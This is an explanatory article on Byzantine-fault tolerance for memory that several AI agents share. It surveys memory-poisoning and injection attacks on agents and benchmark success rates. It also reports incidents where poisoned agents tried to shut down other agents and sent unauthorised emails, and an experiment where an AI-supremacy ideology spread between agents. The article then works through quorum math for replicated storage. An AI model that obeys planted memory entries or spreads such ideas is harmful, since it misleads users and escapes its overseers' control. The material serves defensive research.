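# Protecting the shared memory of AI agents from corrupted contributors

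## The shared memory, the corrupted writer and four things protection can mean

A language-model agent is a program that calls a language model in a loop and lets it use tools, such as a web search or a code interpreter, until it finishes a task. The model keeps nothing from one session to the next, so anything the agent needs to remember must be stored outside the model. A shared memory is such a store that several agents can read and at least some of them can write to. It lets each agent use what another has already found out. However, *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting state, points out that what one agent writes may take effect for another, and this applies to false entries too.

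The number of unreliable writers a shared memory can safely have depends on which of four things people want to protect: the stored text, the record of who wrote it, the agents' agreement with one another, or the truth of the entries. A writer can damage one of these without affecting another.

Suppose seven agents buy parts for a manufacturer. They keep a shared file of suppliers' prices, delivery times and inspection results in a database run by one operator. Every agent may read the file and add to it. One supplier sells unsafe parts and has never passed a safety certification, but Agent 3 writes in the file that it has been certified.

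### From one agent's note to another agent's prompt

LangChain's *Stores*, a documentation page for a framework that developers use to build agents, shows in code how such an entry gets from one agent to another. Agent 3's program calls a function named "put" with a namespace (in effect a folder), a key that identifies the entry, and the content. If the developer has switched on search by meaning, the store runs the text through an embedding model, which turns it into a long list of numbers. Texts about similar things get similar lists, and these lists form the index. Some days later, agent 5 has to order brake parts, and its program sends the store a query. The store turns the query into numbers in the same way, ranks the entries by how closely their numbers match, and returns the best few (three, in LangChain's example). The program then adds the text of those entries, including agent 3's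 sentence, to agent 5's next prompt to the language model.

Nothing in this cycle depends on who agent 3 is. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system as a triple (S, W, R), where S is the store, W is a write function that turns the agent's current context into an update of S, and R is a retrieval function that takes a query and returns a subset of the entries. R takes no input that identifies the writer. *MAP-Graph* (2026) notes that a relevance score computed from content alone cannot show which source an entry derives from, or whether someone has since marked that source as untrusted. LangChain lists five attributes for a stored item: content, key, namespace, creation time and last update time. A developer can put the agent's name in the namespace or the content, but the name is then only more text that the writer supplied.

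Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a different arrangement, in which the store is a directory of text documents that an agent reads and edits with its ordinary file tools. Changes carry over to every session that shares the store, and a session can both read and write unless the developer restricts it. The system keeps each change as a separate version and records which session made it, which is more than LangChain's five attributes provide. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, several agents can work on one store at the same time.

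Ding and colleagues put a validation step between writing an entry and letting agents use it. Research has mostly neglected this step. In their survey, 269 works deal with retrieval and 200 with writing, but only 87 deal with validation, and most of those treat it implicitly, as a filter at retrieval. Dash and colleagues found the same gap in working systems, where typically nothing checks an entry after the model has decided to save it. The structure of the prompt doesn't provide a later check either, because the model receives agent 3's sentence in the same run of tokens as its own instructions, with no built-in boundary between what it should obey and what it should only consider.

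### How a writer becomes corrupted

A corrupted writer is one whose entries other agents cannot rely on, whatever the cause. The supplier file has n = 7 writers, of which f = 1 is corrupted. Agent 3 could have become corrupted in several ways.

An attacker may have taken control of the agent directly. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, from the software-security organisation OWASP, describes a vulnerability in which a developer copied a code repository, let an agent help, and approved the installation of a dependency. The attacker's payload then entered the agent's persistent memory and influenced its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives in every session. That one approval changed the agent's behaviour across projects and after reboots. Alternatively, the agent may have been hostile from the day it joined. Ahn and Chang (2026), in *When Successful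 Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface*, built such an insider. With no special access to the memory, it helped its team reach a correct answer, inserted a misleading passage into its own contribution, and let the system save the whole exchange as a record of success.

Perhaps more often, the attacker does not tamper with the agent and only leaves something for it to read. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) describes a scenario in which a shared document contains hidden instructions. The assistant processes the document and does nothing unusual. Days later, a message in an unrelated conversation triggers the instructions, and the assistant writes the attacker's content into its memory. *Caging the Agents* (2026) recounts an incident documented by Shapira and colleagues, in which someone persuaded an agent they did not own to write a "constitution" with them and link to it from its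 memory file. The text was on a web page that outsiders could edit. New instructions appeared there, and the agent tried to shut down other agents and sent unauthorised emails.

Hidden commands are not even necessary. Dash and colleagues distinguish four channels through which content reaches memory:

- an explicit instruction to save something;
- a standing rule in the system prompt to save whatever seems relevant;
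- the summary an agent makes when its context fills up or a session ends;
- the conversion of a finished task into a reusable procedure.

Suppose agent 3 has a standing rule to save useful facts about suppliers, and the unsafe supplier emails it a plain sentence saying the firm is certified. The sentence fits the rule, and it contains no instructions, so a filter that looks for suspicious ones will not catch it. Dash and colleagues tested attacks on two agent systems. The attacks succeeded about half the time on average, and the systems that wrote and retrieved memories more aggressively were easier to exploit. Their study excluded stores that several users share. Sharing a store exposes more readers to the problem and does not by itself add a check.

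An agent can also corrupt the memory by honest mistake. Agent 3 may have read "certification pending" and saved "certified", or confused the supplier with a certified firm of a similar name. *HaluMem* (2025), a benchmark for memory systems, counts several ways an update can go wrong without an attacker: the system alters old information incorrectly, omits the new information, or ends up with contradictory versions. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) examines a store that an agent fills by itself, also without an attacker, and concludes that a defence designed around an adversary does not limit this kind of contamination.

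### Byzantine faults and the worst case

Computer scientists were calling components like agent 3 "Byzantine" long before language models existed. The term comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which imagines generals camped around an enemy city who can communicate only by messenger and must agree on a plan, although some of them are traitors. The loyal generals follow the agreed procedure, while the traitors "may do anything they wish". Similarly, a component with a Byzantine fault may crash, stay silent, send nonsense, send conflicting messages to different neighbours, or collude with other faulty components. It may also behave perfectly for as long as that suits an attacker. The fault need not be malicious, and *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) names software errors as well as attacks as causes.

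The other six agents cannot tell an agent that misread a certificate from one that a criminal controls, so it makes sense to treat the two alike. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) defines Byzantine agents to include both those that follow the protocol but produce wrong answers and those that deviate at will. Its main experiments also use seven agents, three of them Byzantine: one adversary and two that merely run on a weaker model. Good conduct doesn't show that an agent is safe either, since Ahn and Chang's insider did its job correctly while it planted its payload. A guarantee that holds against arbitrary behaviour also holds against every milder kind, so nobody has to work out what is wrong with agent 3 before relying on the guarantee.

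Such guarantees require a lot of resources. Lamport and colleagues saw only one way to reduce the requirements, by assuming something about the type of failure, for instance that a computer may fail to respond but will never respond incorrectly. That assumption doesn't hold for language models, which can respond incorrectly. It would be more reasonable to assume that honest mistakes are independent, since an agent that misreads a document isn't coordinating with others. Even this is doubtful. *Beyond Federated Learning* (2026), on sharing experience between clinical agents, warns that agents with similar architectures may tend to hallucinate together. If seven agents write the same honest mistake to the shared file, their entries look much like a coordinated attack.

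*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that the classical guarantees do not apply to networks of language-model agents at all, because those guarantees assume deterministic, verifiable components and a fixed number of corrupted ones. This claim is too broad. Castro and Liskov require determinism only of the servers that carry out requests, and a server can store a sentence deterministically even if the model that wrote it is unpredictable. The objection is stronger where the agents themselves must compute and compare answers, since two honest agents may word the same finding differently.

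The fixed number is a problem for a shared memory because contamination can spread from agent to agent through messages, files and shared stores, as *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes. If agent 5 reads the false entry and writes a new one that recommends the supplier, agent 5 has also become an unreliable writer, even though it had no direct contact with an attacker. A limit of "at most f corrupted writers" has to cover every writer the error has reached by the time someone reads the file.

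### Storage integrity, attribution, agreement and truth

*Storage integrity* means that the database gives readers the entries that the agents wrote, unaltered and up to date. An operator who does not trust every machine can keep copies, called replicas, on several servers and accept an answer only when a large enough set of them, called a quorum, supports it. Castro and Liskov designed such a system, but acknowledged that a faulty client "can write garbage data to some shared file", which the servers will then preserve. Their design limits the damage through access control, which determines who may write to a file.

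*Attribution* means that every entry can be traced to the writer that made it, and that the writer cannot deny making it. The usual tool is a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. *MemLineage* (2026) applies signatures to agent memory, with separate keys for the user, the agent and any other party that may write. One host program holds all the keys, so the signatures are only as trustworthy as that host. Without such a mechanism, attribution fails easily. *Is it my preference?* (2026) studied memory systems that condense conversations into entries and found that they could record an attacker's statement as the user's own. When a model later retrieved the entry, nothing in it identified the attacker as the source.

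*Agreement* means that all uncorrupted agents hold the same entry or reach the same decision. Lamport and colleagues split it into two conditions: all loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, that order must be the one the commander sent. If the commander is a traitor, only the first condition applies, so the loyal lieutenants need only obey the same order, whatever it is. They note that in real machines a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and a solution to the generals' problem can only ensure that all processors use the same value. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in multi-agent systems, similarly notes that language-model agents may agree strongly even when their evidence is compromised or comes from a common source.

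*Truth* means that the entry matches the facts, and no property of the stored bytes can establish that. Lee and colleagues use questions with known correct answers, many of them mathematical, so an agent can judge a neighbour's answer by working through it. An agent can't verify a supplier's status this way, because someone has to look outside the file to find out whether an inspector ever issued a certificate. Even designs that carefully control shared memory tend not to check whether entries are true. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) regulates who may read an entry, which version is current, where the entry came from and how it moves between agents, but an entry can meet all these requirements and still be false.

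Agent 3's entry can do so as well. Suppose the operator's database works flawlessly, agent 3 signs the entry with a key only it holds, and the other six agents retrieve the entry. Each receives exactly the sentence agent 3 wrote, so storage integrity holds. The signature is valid and agent 3 cannot disown it, so attribution holds. All six approve the supplier, so agreement holds, but the supplier's parts are still unsafe.

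A memory can meet one goal but fail another in other ways too. Even with a flawless database, agents may disagree because each sees only the entries its query retrieves. An agent that searches for certificates will find agent 3's entry, but one that searches for prices may never see it and may decide differently. The memory can also credit a true entry to the wrong writer.

Each goal therefore needs its own tolerance. The tolerance for goal X is the largest f such that X still holds when any f of the n writers are corrupted, whatever they do. If the agents accept every entry unchecked, the tolerance for the truth of the supplier file is zero, since agent 3 alone was enough to make it false. Storage integrity depends on the number b of corrupted replicas rather than the number of corrupted writers, because an agent that writes falsehoods does not alter anyone's stored copy.

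A tolerance also means little unless the memory remains usable. A file that rejects every entry keeps out real certificates along with false ones. The memory must therefore also satisfy a condition computer scientists call liveness, which means that valid reads, writes and decisions must eventually go through.

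## What one bad entry does to the agents that read it

Agent 3's false entry in the supplier file does damage only if the memory system keeps it and another agent retrieves it and acts on it. Researchers have measured all three steps, mostly with a single agent whose later sessions read what an earlier session saved. This setup resembles a shared file because the sessions are connected only through the memory store.

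### From a saved entry to a wrong action

Dash and colleagues ran their attacks with MPBench, their benchmark of 3,240 test cases. In each case, an agent doing a routine task comes across planted content, for instance in an email or a file. The researchers then search the agent's memory for that content or a paraphrase of it. If they find it, they check whether the agent follows it when given a related request in a later session.

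They trace the attacks to nine weaknesses: two in the language model, two in the prompts and five in the surrounding software. The model mixes instructions with data and loses track of which source a statement came from. The prompts do not tell it to keep untrusted sources out of its summaries. An attacker can also make a document long enough to fill the context, so the agent writes its summary while the planted text is still there.

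Six classes of attack exploit these weaknesses:

- an open command to remember something;
- a command that takes effect once the user gives a common reply, such as agreeing to a suggestion;
- a claim repeated so often that the summary keeps it;
- a plausible false fact that fits the agent's rule about what to save;
- an invented record of a past success;
- a task that leads the agent to save a reusable procedure with a harmful step in it.

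The two agent systems in the study, OpenClaw and Hermes, ran on the same model, but the attacks succeeded far more often against Hermes. OpenClaw saved the planted content in 34% of cases on average and later acted on 17% of what it had saved. For Hermes the figures were 67% and 65%. Multiplying the two rates for each class of attack and then averaging gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Hermes saves more freely, and it puts its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw's memory enters the prompt only when the agent searches it.

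A supplier's email that falsely mentions a certificate belongs to the fourth class, the plausible false fact. OpenClaw saved 8% of these and acted on 6% of the saved ones, or about one attempt in 200. Hermes saved 65% and acted on 42% of those, which is more than one attempt in four. Both used the same model, so the design of the memory changed the risk about fiftyfold. The absolute rates are less certain because Dash and colleagues tested only one model, GPT-OSS-120B. They also put the content of emails and web pages in a labelled block and told the model to treat it as untrusted, but real agents often get no such label.

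Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, found higher rates. They tried 16 attack scenarios on five memory designs and four models, after filling each memory with the events of a simulated working week. In one scenario, an email states that a colleague's address has changed, and when the user later asks the agent to write to that colleague, the message goes to the attacker. The memories kept the planted content about 98% of the time, because most of these designs save every incoming message in some form. The agents acted on it about 60% of the time, partly because the researchers had reworded each message until it closely matched the kind of request they expected from the user. The least vulnerable design, ExpeL, stores past sequences of actions, which its agents treated more as examples than as facts. They still acted on the planted content between 28% and 63%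 of the time, depending on the model.

Both studies check for one later action. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) follows a single poisoned tool result through many later tasks. The benchmark has 155 sequences of sessions, and the agent updates its memory as normal after each session. The table gives results for the 93 sequences that stay within one field of work, such as banking or travel, with GPT-5.6-Luna as the model. The last column gives results after a second model repeatedly revised the attack text to suit each memory system.

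| Memory system | Runs in which it saved the poison | Later tasks in which it retrieved the poison | Later tasks in which the agent acted on it | The same, with revised attack text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 44% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 9% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 21% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 30% |

Four of the five systems saved the attack text almost every time, so most of the difference between systems arose afterwards. Graphiti stores whole episodes but answers queries with short facts extracted from them. In one banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, the store held the attack text word for word, but the facts Graphiti returned did not include it.

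Poison has less effect when the memory already holds many ordinary entries. When the researchers first loaded about 50 ordinary conversations, agents acted on the poison in at most about 5% of later tasks, and in none with Letta. With Memora, however, the attack still worked at least once in 45% of the runs. A large shared file might give similar protection on topics with many entries, but it would give less on a question such as one supplier's certification, where agent 3's entry may be the only one that matches the query.

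### MINJA and its critics

An earlier attack, MINJA, targets memory shared by several users. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) describes the attacker as an ordinary user who can only send the agent queries. These queries lead the agent to save a chain of reasoning that connects another user's likely question to a wrong answer. When that user asks the question, the agent retrieves the record and follows it. In the reported tests, the attack got its records into memory over 95% of the time and, on most datasets, misled the agent over 70% of the time.

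Later work disputed how far these figures apply outside the laboratory. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) argues that the evaluation mostly used idealised or controlled settings. Torres and colleagues object that the attacker must talk to the agent directly, which for a personal assistant would require the user's credentials. This objection mostly does not apply to a shared memory, which is designed to let several parties write to it.

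The most damaging criticism of MINJA is that it assumes the memory keeps text as it arrives, whereas many current systems extract the main facts and rewrite them. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the attack again with one poisoned record among 2,000 harmless ones. In a store that keeps text verbatim, the attack misled a personal, a medical and a financial agent in 45%, 6% and 29% of attempts. With A-MEM, which rewrites what it stores, the rates fell to 26% for the personal agent and 17% for the financial one, but rose to 11% for the medical one. With two other selective systems, LangMem and Mem0, all the rates fell, to between 1% and 14%. Extraction tends to drop parts of the reasoning chain or split it across several entries, so a later query does not recover the whole chain.

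Selective storage is still a poor defence. Wang and colleagues designed an attack to survive rewriting, and it succeeded in 77% to 95% of attempts on the same three systems, provided that the later query contained a trigger phrase. Agent 3's entry would not need such engineering to be saved, because extractors are built to keep short, self-contained claims. When the researchers submitted their malicious statements without a trigger, the selective systems kept 87% to 100% of them, although the test queries never retrieved them.

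### How a reader becomes a corrupted writer

An agent that accepts a bad entry may write its claim into memory again. Yang and colleagues observed this even with a single agent. In A-MEM, with the revised attack text, 63% of the later retrievals that returned any poison included an entry that did not exist or was still harmless just after the attack. The agent had since written the poison into it.

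In a team, the copy can pass to another agent without the two conversing. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) describes one example, in which the system promotes an agent's item to shared memory. Ding and colleagues cite experiments in which poison spread more readily through shared memories than through separate ones. They also cite work on "memory contagion", in which biased evaluations in stored records affected later agents. That work found no safe level of contamination, even with idealised memory consolidation.

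*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of how ideas spread between agents. It defines a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads an agent to pass it on. In the first experiment, six coding agents shared a workspace for 30 turns each. The researchers gave one agent a system prompt containing an ideology and a drive to spread it. This agent could only message the others. The researchers counted another agent as infected only if its own memory file clearly advocated the ideology at the end.

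Harmless causes, such as protecting whales, spread more easily than harmful ones. An ideology of AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 or Qwen 3.5, but not among agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Adoption was low when the first agent could reach only one teammate, who then had to pass the idea to the rest. A shared file removes this bottleneck because every reader sees each writer's entries directly.

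The second experiment tested longer chains. Two agents met, exchanged messages, and then kept only their files. Each infected agent then met a new partner. If an infected agent converts a partner with probability p, the idea tends to keep spreading when each infected agent meets more than 1/p others, or more than two when p = 0.5.

The probability that an agent infected its next partner depended heavily on where it had saved the text. Agents that had copied it into the file that feeds their system prompt infected 55% of their next partners, while agents that had saved it in an ordinary file infected 17%, mostly because they never mentioned it. This fits the difference between Hermes and OpenClaw, since the system that always loads its memory into the prompt was also more vulnerable.

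These rates do not carry over directly to agent 3's entry. The researchers evolved their texts over many generations to spread, whereas a false certificate contains no request to copy it and spreads only if agents repeat it in their normal work. But some models refused the evolved texts because they recognised self-replication, which they would not find in a line about a certificate. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the present risk real but limited. Their evolved texts failed to spread by words alone on a simulated social network, and the researchers found no very successful case on Moltbook, a real network for agents. A short warning in the system prompt made agents almost immune, and some of the warned agents persuaded infected partners to delete the text.

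### What the rest of the team can correct

In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) tested whether uncorrupted agents correct an error introduced by another agent. All the agents tried to answer correctly, but some had read a false passage. A single agent that read a relevant false passage lost between 12 and 43 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the model and the task. The researchers then had three agents debate, varied how many of them had read the passage, and compared the results with a majority vote among three independent answers that included the same number of misinformed ones.

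With one misinformed agent in three, debate was never significantly better than counting the agents' answers without debate. On moral questions, debate that ended in a vote was 7 to 12 points worse than counting, because the misinformed agent sometimes persuaded the others, who would otherwise have outvoted it. Uninformed agents that disagreed with it switched to its answer no more often than to any other dissenter's, so its arguments were not unusually convincing. Its influence came from disagreeing more often and from its place in the speaking order. Others adopted its answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last, and in at most 17% when it spoke first.

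Debate helped when two or all three agents had read the false passage. When it ended in a vote, the group scored up to 24 points higher than when the agents' answers were simply counted. Even so, a group in which all three agents had read the passage scored well below a single uninformed agent.

In groups of five with a correct majority, only 10% to 36% of the misinformed agents that began with a wrong answer held the correct one at the end. The group could reach the right decision while most of these agents stayed wrong. In the supplier file, a majority vote would stop one bad order, but agent 3 could write the same claim again the next day.

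At the opposite extreme, all the other agents give the reader the same false claim. In *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, Xu, An and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with known answers, first alone and then after a group of other agents had all argued for the same wrong answer. They counted how many initially correct answers became wrong. To imitate memory, they also had the model summarize the discussion and answer later from the summary alone.

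When the group had no assigned roles, GPT-5 lost 27% of its correct answers during the discussion but only 3% when it worked from the summary. The loss fell slightly for Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 53% to 49%, and rose for the small model Llama 3.1 8B, from 62% to 85%. Condensing a discussion into memory can remove an error or entrench it, depending on the model. The paper highlights an even larger drop for GPT-5 after a discussion with assigned roles, from 31% to 1.7%. However, the 1.7% figure conflicts with the 39% total error rate the paper reports for the same condition. GPT-5 got 17.6% wrong when asked alone, so losing 1.7% of its correct answers could raise the total to about 19% at most.

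One other agent giving a false answer caused GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku to abandon about 37% of their correct answers, and seven caused them to abandon about 56%. If two readers of agent 3's entry repeat it, the next reader finds three seemingly independent entries, although the two repeats add no evidence.

### Growth in a team of seven

Suppose the seven purchasing agents use a procedure proved safe for up to two corrupted writers. On Monday only agent 3 is corrupted, so f = 1 and the procedure seems able to tolerate one more.

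Let q be the chance that, on a given day, an uncorrupted agent reads one corrupted writer's claim, believes it and writes it into the file again. If f writers already make the claim, and each independently has probability q of misleading the reader, the reader becomes corrupted that day with probability 1 − (1 − q)^f. For example, q would be 0.1 if an agent looked up the supplier one day in three, believed the entry 60% of the time, and recorded its own version in half of those cases. The 60% is the average rate at which agents acted on planted content in an experiment by Torres and colleagues, and the other two numbers are assumptions.

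On the first day, each of the six uncorrupted agents has a 10% chance of adopting the claim, so the expected number of new corrupted writers is 6 × 0.1 = 0.6. The chance that all six escape is 0.9^6, or 53%. If exactly one of them adopts it, f becomes 2, and each of the remaining five faces a daily risk of 1 − 0.9² = 19%. Repeating the calculation day by day, with nobody correcting the file, gives the chance that at least three writers are corrupted and the proof no longer applies:

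| Working days | q = 0.1 | q = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 1% |
| 2 | 41% | 3% |
| 5 | 89% | 17% |
| 10 | 99% | 44% |
| 20 | over 99% | 80% |

Making the readers five times more careful delays the failure by some weeks but does not prevent it. Correcting the error faster than agents adopt it can prevent the failure. By the 1/p rule of Papadopoulos and colleagues, with p = 0.1 the error tends to grow if each corrupted writer's claim gets more than ten chances to mislead someone before it is repaired. With six readers a day, a claim gets ten chances before the end of the second day.

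The proof is still correct, but its premise, f ≤ 2, was true on Monday and may be false by Wednesday, even though the attacker has done nothing more. A guarantee with a fixed f therefore needs to specify when that limit must hold. The designer can either require f to stay within the limit until the last agent has acted on the file, or keep f from growing, for example by preventing agents from recording something they only read in the file as their own finding.

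The number of corrupted writers also depends on the claim. An agent that has accepted the false certificate may still report prices and delivery times correctly, so there can be three corrupted writers on one question and none on another.

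## Corrupted storage servers and Byzantine quorums

So far the database behind the supplier file has worked correctly, and every false entry has come from an agent. But an attacker who controls the one server that holds the file can change a price, delete an inspection result or show different agents different versions, even if all seven agents write only true entries. An operator can protect against this by keeping r replicas of the file and organising reads and writes so that up to b corrupted replicas cannot change what readers receive.

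### Why two quorums must overlap

A writer sends each new entry to all r replicas but has to stop waiting once a quorum of them has confirmed it. Waiting for all r would be the simplest way to keep the copies identical, but one crashed server could then block every write. The writer can't use a timeout to skip servers that haven't answered, because on a network with no fixed limit on delays, it can't tell a slow server from a dead one.

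Some replicas may then still hold the old version, and a reader that contacted only those would get outdated information. A quorum system avoids this by requiring any two quorums to share at least one replica. With five replicas, for example, any three can form a quorum, because any two groups of three must overlap.

An overlap of one replica is enough if servers can only crash. If a server can be corrupted, the one shared replica may be the corrupted one. It can return the old version, and the other two replicas in the reader's quorum, though uncorrupted, will do the same because the update never reached them. In *Byzantine quorum systems*, Malkhi and Reiter (1998) worked out how large the overlap must be when servers can be corrupted. For their main results, they assume that the clients, here the agents, follow the protocol. They also assume that messages between uncorrupted parties eventually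 arrive and that the recipient can tell who sent them.

### Reading and writing with timestamps

In Malkhi and Reiter's protocol, each replica stores a value together with a timestamp, which is a version number rather than a time of day. Each writer adds its own name to the number, so two writers never choose the same timestamp. An agent writes as follows:

1. It asks the replicas for their current timestamps and waits until a full quorum has answered.
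2. It chooses a timestamp higher than all of those and higher than any it has used before.
3. It sends the value and the new timestamp to the replicas until every member of some quorum has acknowledged them.

An uncorrupted replica replaces its copy only if the new timestamp is higher than the one it holds, but it sends an acknowledgement either way. A delayed message therefore cannot overwrite a newer entry. If a corrupted replica reports a timestamp that is far too high in step 1, the only effect is that the writer skips some numbers.

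An agent reads by collecting a value and timestamp from every member of a quorum and applying a rule to choose among them. With the right rule and enough overlap between quorums, a read that doesn't coincide with a write returns the most recently written value. The right rule depends on whether the agent can recognise a forged entry.

### The thresholds for signed and unsigned entries

Suppose first that each writer signs its entries, and that the signature covers both the value and the timestamp. A corrupted server cannot alter a signed entry without the reader noticing, but it can ignore an update and keep returning the old entry, whose signature is still valid. In Malkhi and Reiter's example, a corrupted server in a public-key database could hide the revocation of a stolen key.

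The reader discards entries with invalid signatures and takes the remaining one with the highest timestamp. To be sure of getting the latest write, the reader's quorum must include at least one uncorrupted replica that received it. Up to b of the replicas shared by the read and write quorums may be corrupted, so the two quorums must share at least b + 1 replicas. Malkhi and Reiter call this a dissemination quorum system.

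The number of replicas follows from two conditions. Let every quorum have q members.

- **Overlap:** two quorums of q replicas out of r share at least 2q − r members, so 2q − r ≥ b + 1.
- **Availability:** the b corrupted replicas may never answer, so the others must be able to form a quorum without them, which means q ≤ r − b.

The largest quorum that availability permits is r − b. Putting this into the overlap condition gives 2(r − b) − r ≥ b + 1, which simplifies to r ≥ 3b + 1.

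Without signatures, a corrupted replica can invent an entry and give it a very high timestamp. The reader therefore accepts a value and timestamp only if at least b + 1 replicas return the same pair, since at least one of them must be uncorrupted. The latest genuine entry must also pass this test, even when all b corrupted replicas are in the overlap and withhold it. The overlap must therefore contain b + 1 uncorrupted replicas in addition to the b corrupted ones, or 2b + 1 in total. The same calculation gives 2(r − b) − r ≥ 2b + 1, so r ≥ 4b + 1. Malkhi and Reiter call this a masking quorum system, and they prove that no choice of quorums gets below either bound in their protocol.

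### Following one corrupted replica through a read

Suppose the operator has four replicas, A to D, and uses quorums of three. Replica C is corrupted. The file records that a batch of brake parts passed inspection, with timestamp 7. A second inspection finds a fault, so agent 2 writes "failed" with timestamp 8. The new entry reaches A, B and C, which acknowledge it, but the message to D is delayed. Agent 5 then reads from B, C and D.

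If the entries are signed, C's best option is to return the old "passed" entry. D returns the same entry because it has nothing newer, and B returns "failed". Agent 5 chooses the validly signed entry with the highest timestamp rather than taking a vote, so it gets "failed" even though two of the three answers are out of date.

Three replicas would not have been enough. Without B, each quorum would have two members, so the write could finish at A and C. Agent 5 could then read from C and D and receive the old entry from both.

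If the entries are unsigned, four replicas are also too few. Agent 5 now accepts only a pair that at least two replicas return. C and D both return "passed" with timestamp 7, while only B returns "failed" with timestamp 8, so Agent 5 discards the true result and accepts the outdated one. Requiring all four replicas to answer would prevent this, but C could then block every read by not answering.

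With a fifth replica, E, and quorums of four, the read works. Suppose agent 2's update reached A, B, C and D, but not E, and agent 5 reads from B, C, D and E. B and D return "failed" with timestamp 8. If C returns the old entry, as E does, then two replicas return each entry and agent 5 chooses the one with the higher timestamp, "failed". If C instead invents a "passed" entry with timestamp 9, no other replica returns that entry and agent 5 discards it. If C doesn't answer, agent 5 can use A in its place.

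### Readers that do not know b

A reader of unsigned entries has to know b to decide how many matching answers to require. Malkhi and Reiter point out that an attacker who controls a reader therefore learns how many replicas it would have to corrupt. Their opaque masking quorum systems avoid this by having the reader take the most common answer, using the higher timestamp to break ties.

This needs a larger overlap. A write may miss b replicas, and a later read may miss b others that received it. The two quorums then share r − 2b replicas, and if b of those are corrupted, only r − 3b uncorrupted replicas can return the new entry. Up to b corrupted and b outdated replicas may all return the same old entry. At least as many replicas must return the new entry as the old one, so r − 3b ≥ 2b, which gives r ≥ 5b.

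| Quorum system | Entries | How the reader chooses | Replicas needed | Smallest set-up for b = 1 | Smallest set-up for b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissemination | Signed | Highest timestamp with a valid signature | 3b + 1 | 4 replicas, quorums of 3 | 7 replicas, quorums of 5 |
| Masking | Unsigned | Highest timestamp among pairs that b + 1 replicas return | 4b + 1 | 5 replicas, quorums of 4 | 9 replicas, quorums of 7 |
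| Opaque | Unsigned | Most common pair | 5b | 5 replicas, quorums of 4 | 10 replicas, quorums of 8 |

For b = 1, the opaque system needs no extra replicas, and the five-replica read above gives the same result under its rule. But it offers only modest secrecy. Malkhi and Reiter write that it can somewhat obscure the system's weak points, perhaps without formally securing them.

### Fewer replicas if the reader can wait

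The bound of 4b + 1 for unsigned entries applies to readers that take a single answer from each replica. *Minimal Byzantine Storage* (Martin, Alvisi and Dahlin, 2002) reduced the bound to 3b + 1 by letting the reader accept further answers from each replica. The writer sends its entry to all replicas but waits for only a quorum to acknowledge it. While a read is in progress, each replica forwards any new entry it receives to the reader. The reader finishes when a full quorum has returned the same value and timestamp.

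In the four-replica example, agent 5 would now need three matching answers. At first it has two copies of "passed", from C and D, and two of "failed", from A and B. When agent 2's delayed message reaches D, D forwards the new entry to agent 5, which then has three matching answers, from A, B and D. The replicas send these extra messages only when a write coincides with the read.

Martin and colleagues also prove that 3b + 1 replicas is the minimum for any protocol in which a writer can tell when its write has finished, whether or not the entries are signed. Signing entries therefore does not reduce the number of replicas needed once readers can listen, though it may still be worth doing for attribution.

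An operator can use even fewer replicas if the writer doesn't need confirmation. In *Small Byzantine Quorum Systems*, Martin, Alvisi and Dahlin let the writer send signed entries without waiting for acknowledgements, relying on the network to deliver them eventually. This requires only 2b + 1 replicas, so 13 servers can tolerate six corrupted ones, compared with four in Malkhi and Reiter's protocol. But agent 2 wouldn't know when its warning about the brake parts had taken effect, so this approach seems a poor choice for a safety notice.

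### Replicas that fail together

An attacker who finds a flaw in one server's operating system can use it on every other server that runs the same system, but a single limit b on the number of corrupted replicas treats every set of b replicas as equally likely to be corrupted. Malkhi and Reiter therefore state their general results in terms of a fail-prone system, which is a list of sets of replicas chosen so that one of the sets contains all the corrupted replicas. "At most b corrupted replicas" is the special case in which the list contains every set of b replicas. The operator can instead, for example, list one set for each data centre, containing all the servers there.

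For unsigned entries, a reader now accepts a value and timestamp only if the replicas that return them do not all fit inside one set on the list. A masking quorum system exists exactly when no four sets on the list together include all the replicas, and a dissemination quorum system exists exactly when no three do. When the list consists of every set of b replicas, these conditions give the earlier minimums of 4b + 1 and 3b + 1 replicas.

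Malkhi and Reiter's partition example shows how much the list can matter. They divide the replicas into m clusters, such as data centres, and assume that at most one cluster is corrupted at any time, though every replica in it may be. They then treat each cluster as a single replica in a system with b = 1. Unsigned entries require at least five clusters, and a quorum needs servers from (m + 3)/2 clusters, rounded up.

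Suppose the operator has 20 servers, four in each of five data centres, and chooses one server in each centre to represent it. A quorum then consists of four servers, the representatives of four centres, and the system withstands the corruption of all four servers in any one centre. Withstanding the corruption of any four of the 20 servers would require quorums of 15 servers. The smaller quorums work only if the list is right, because two corrupted representatives in different centres would be enough to break the system.

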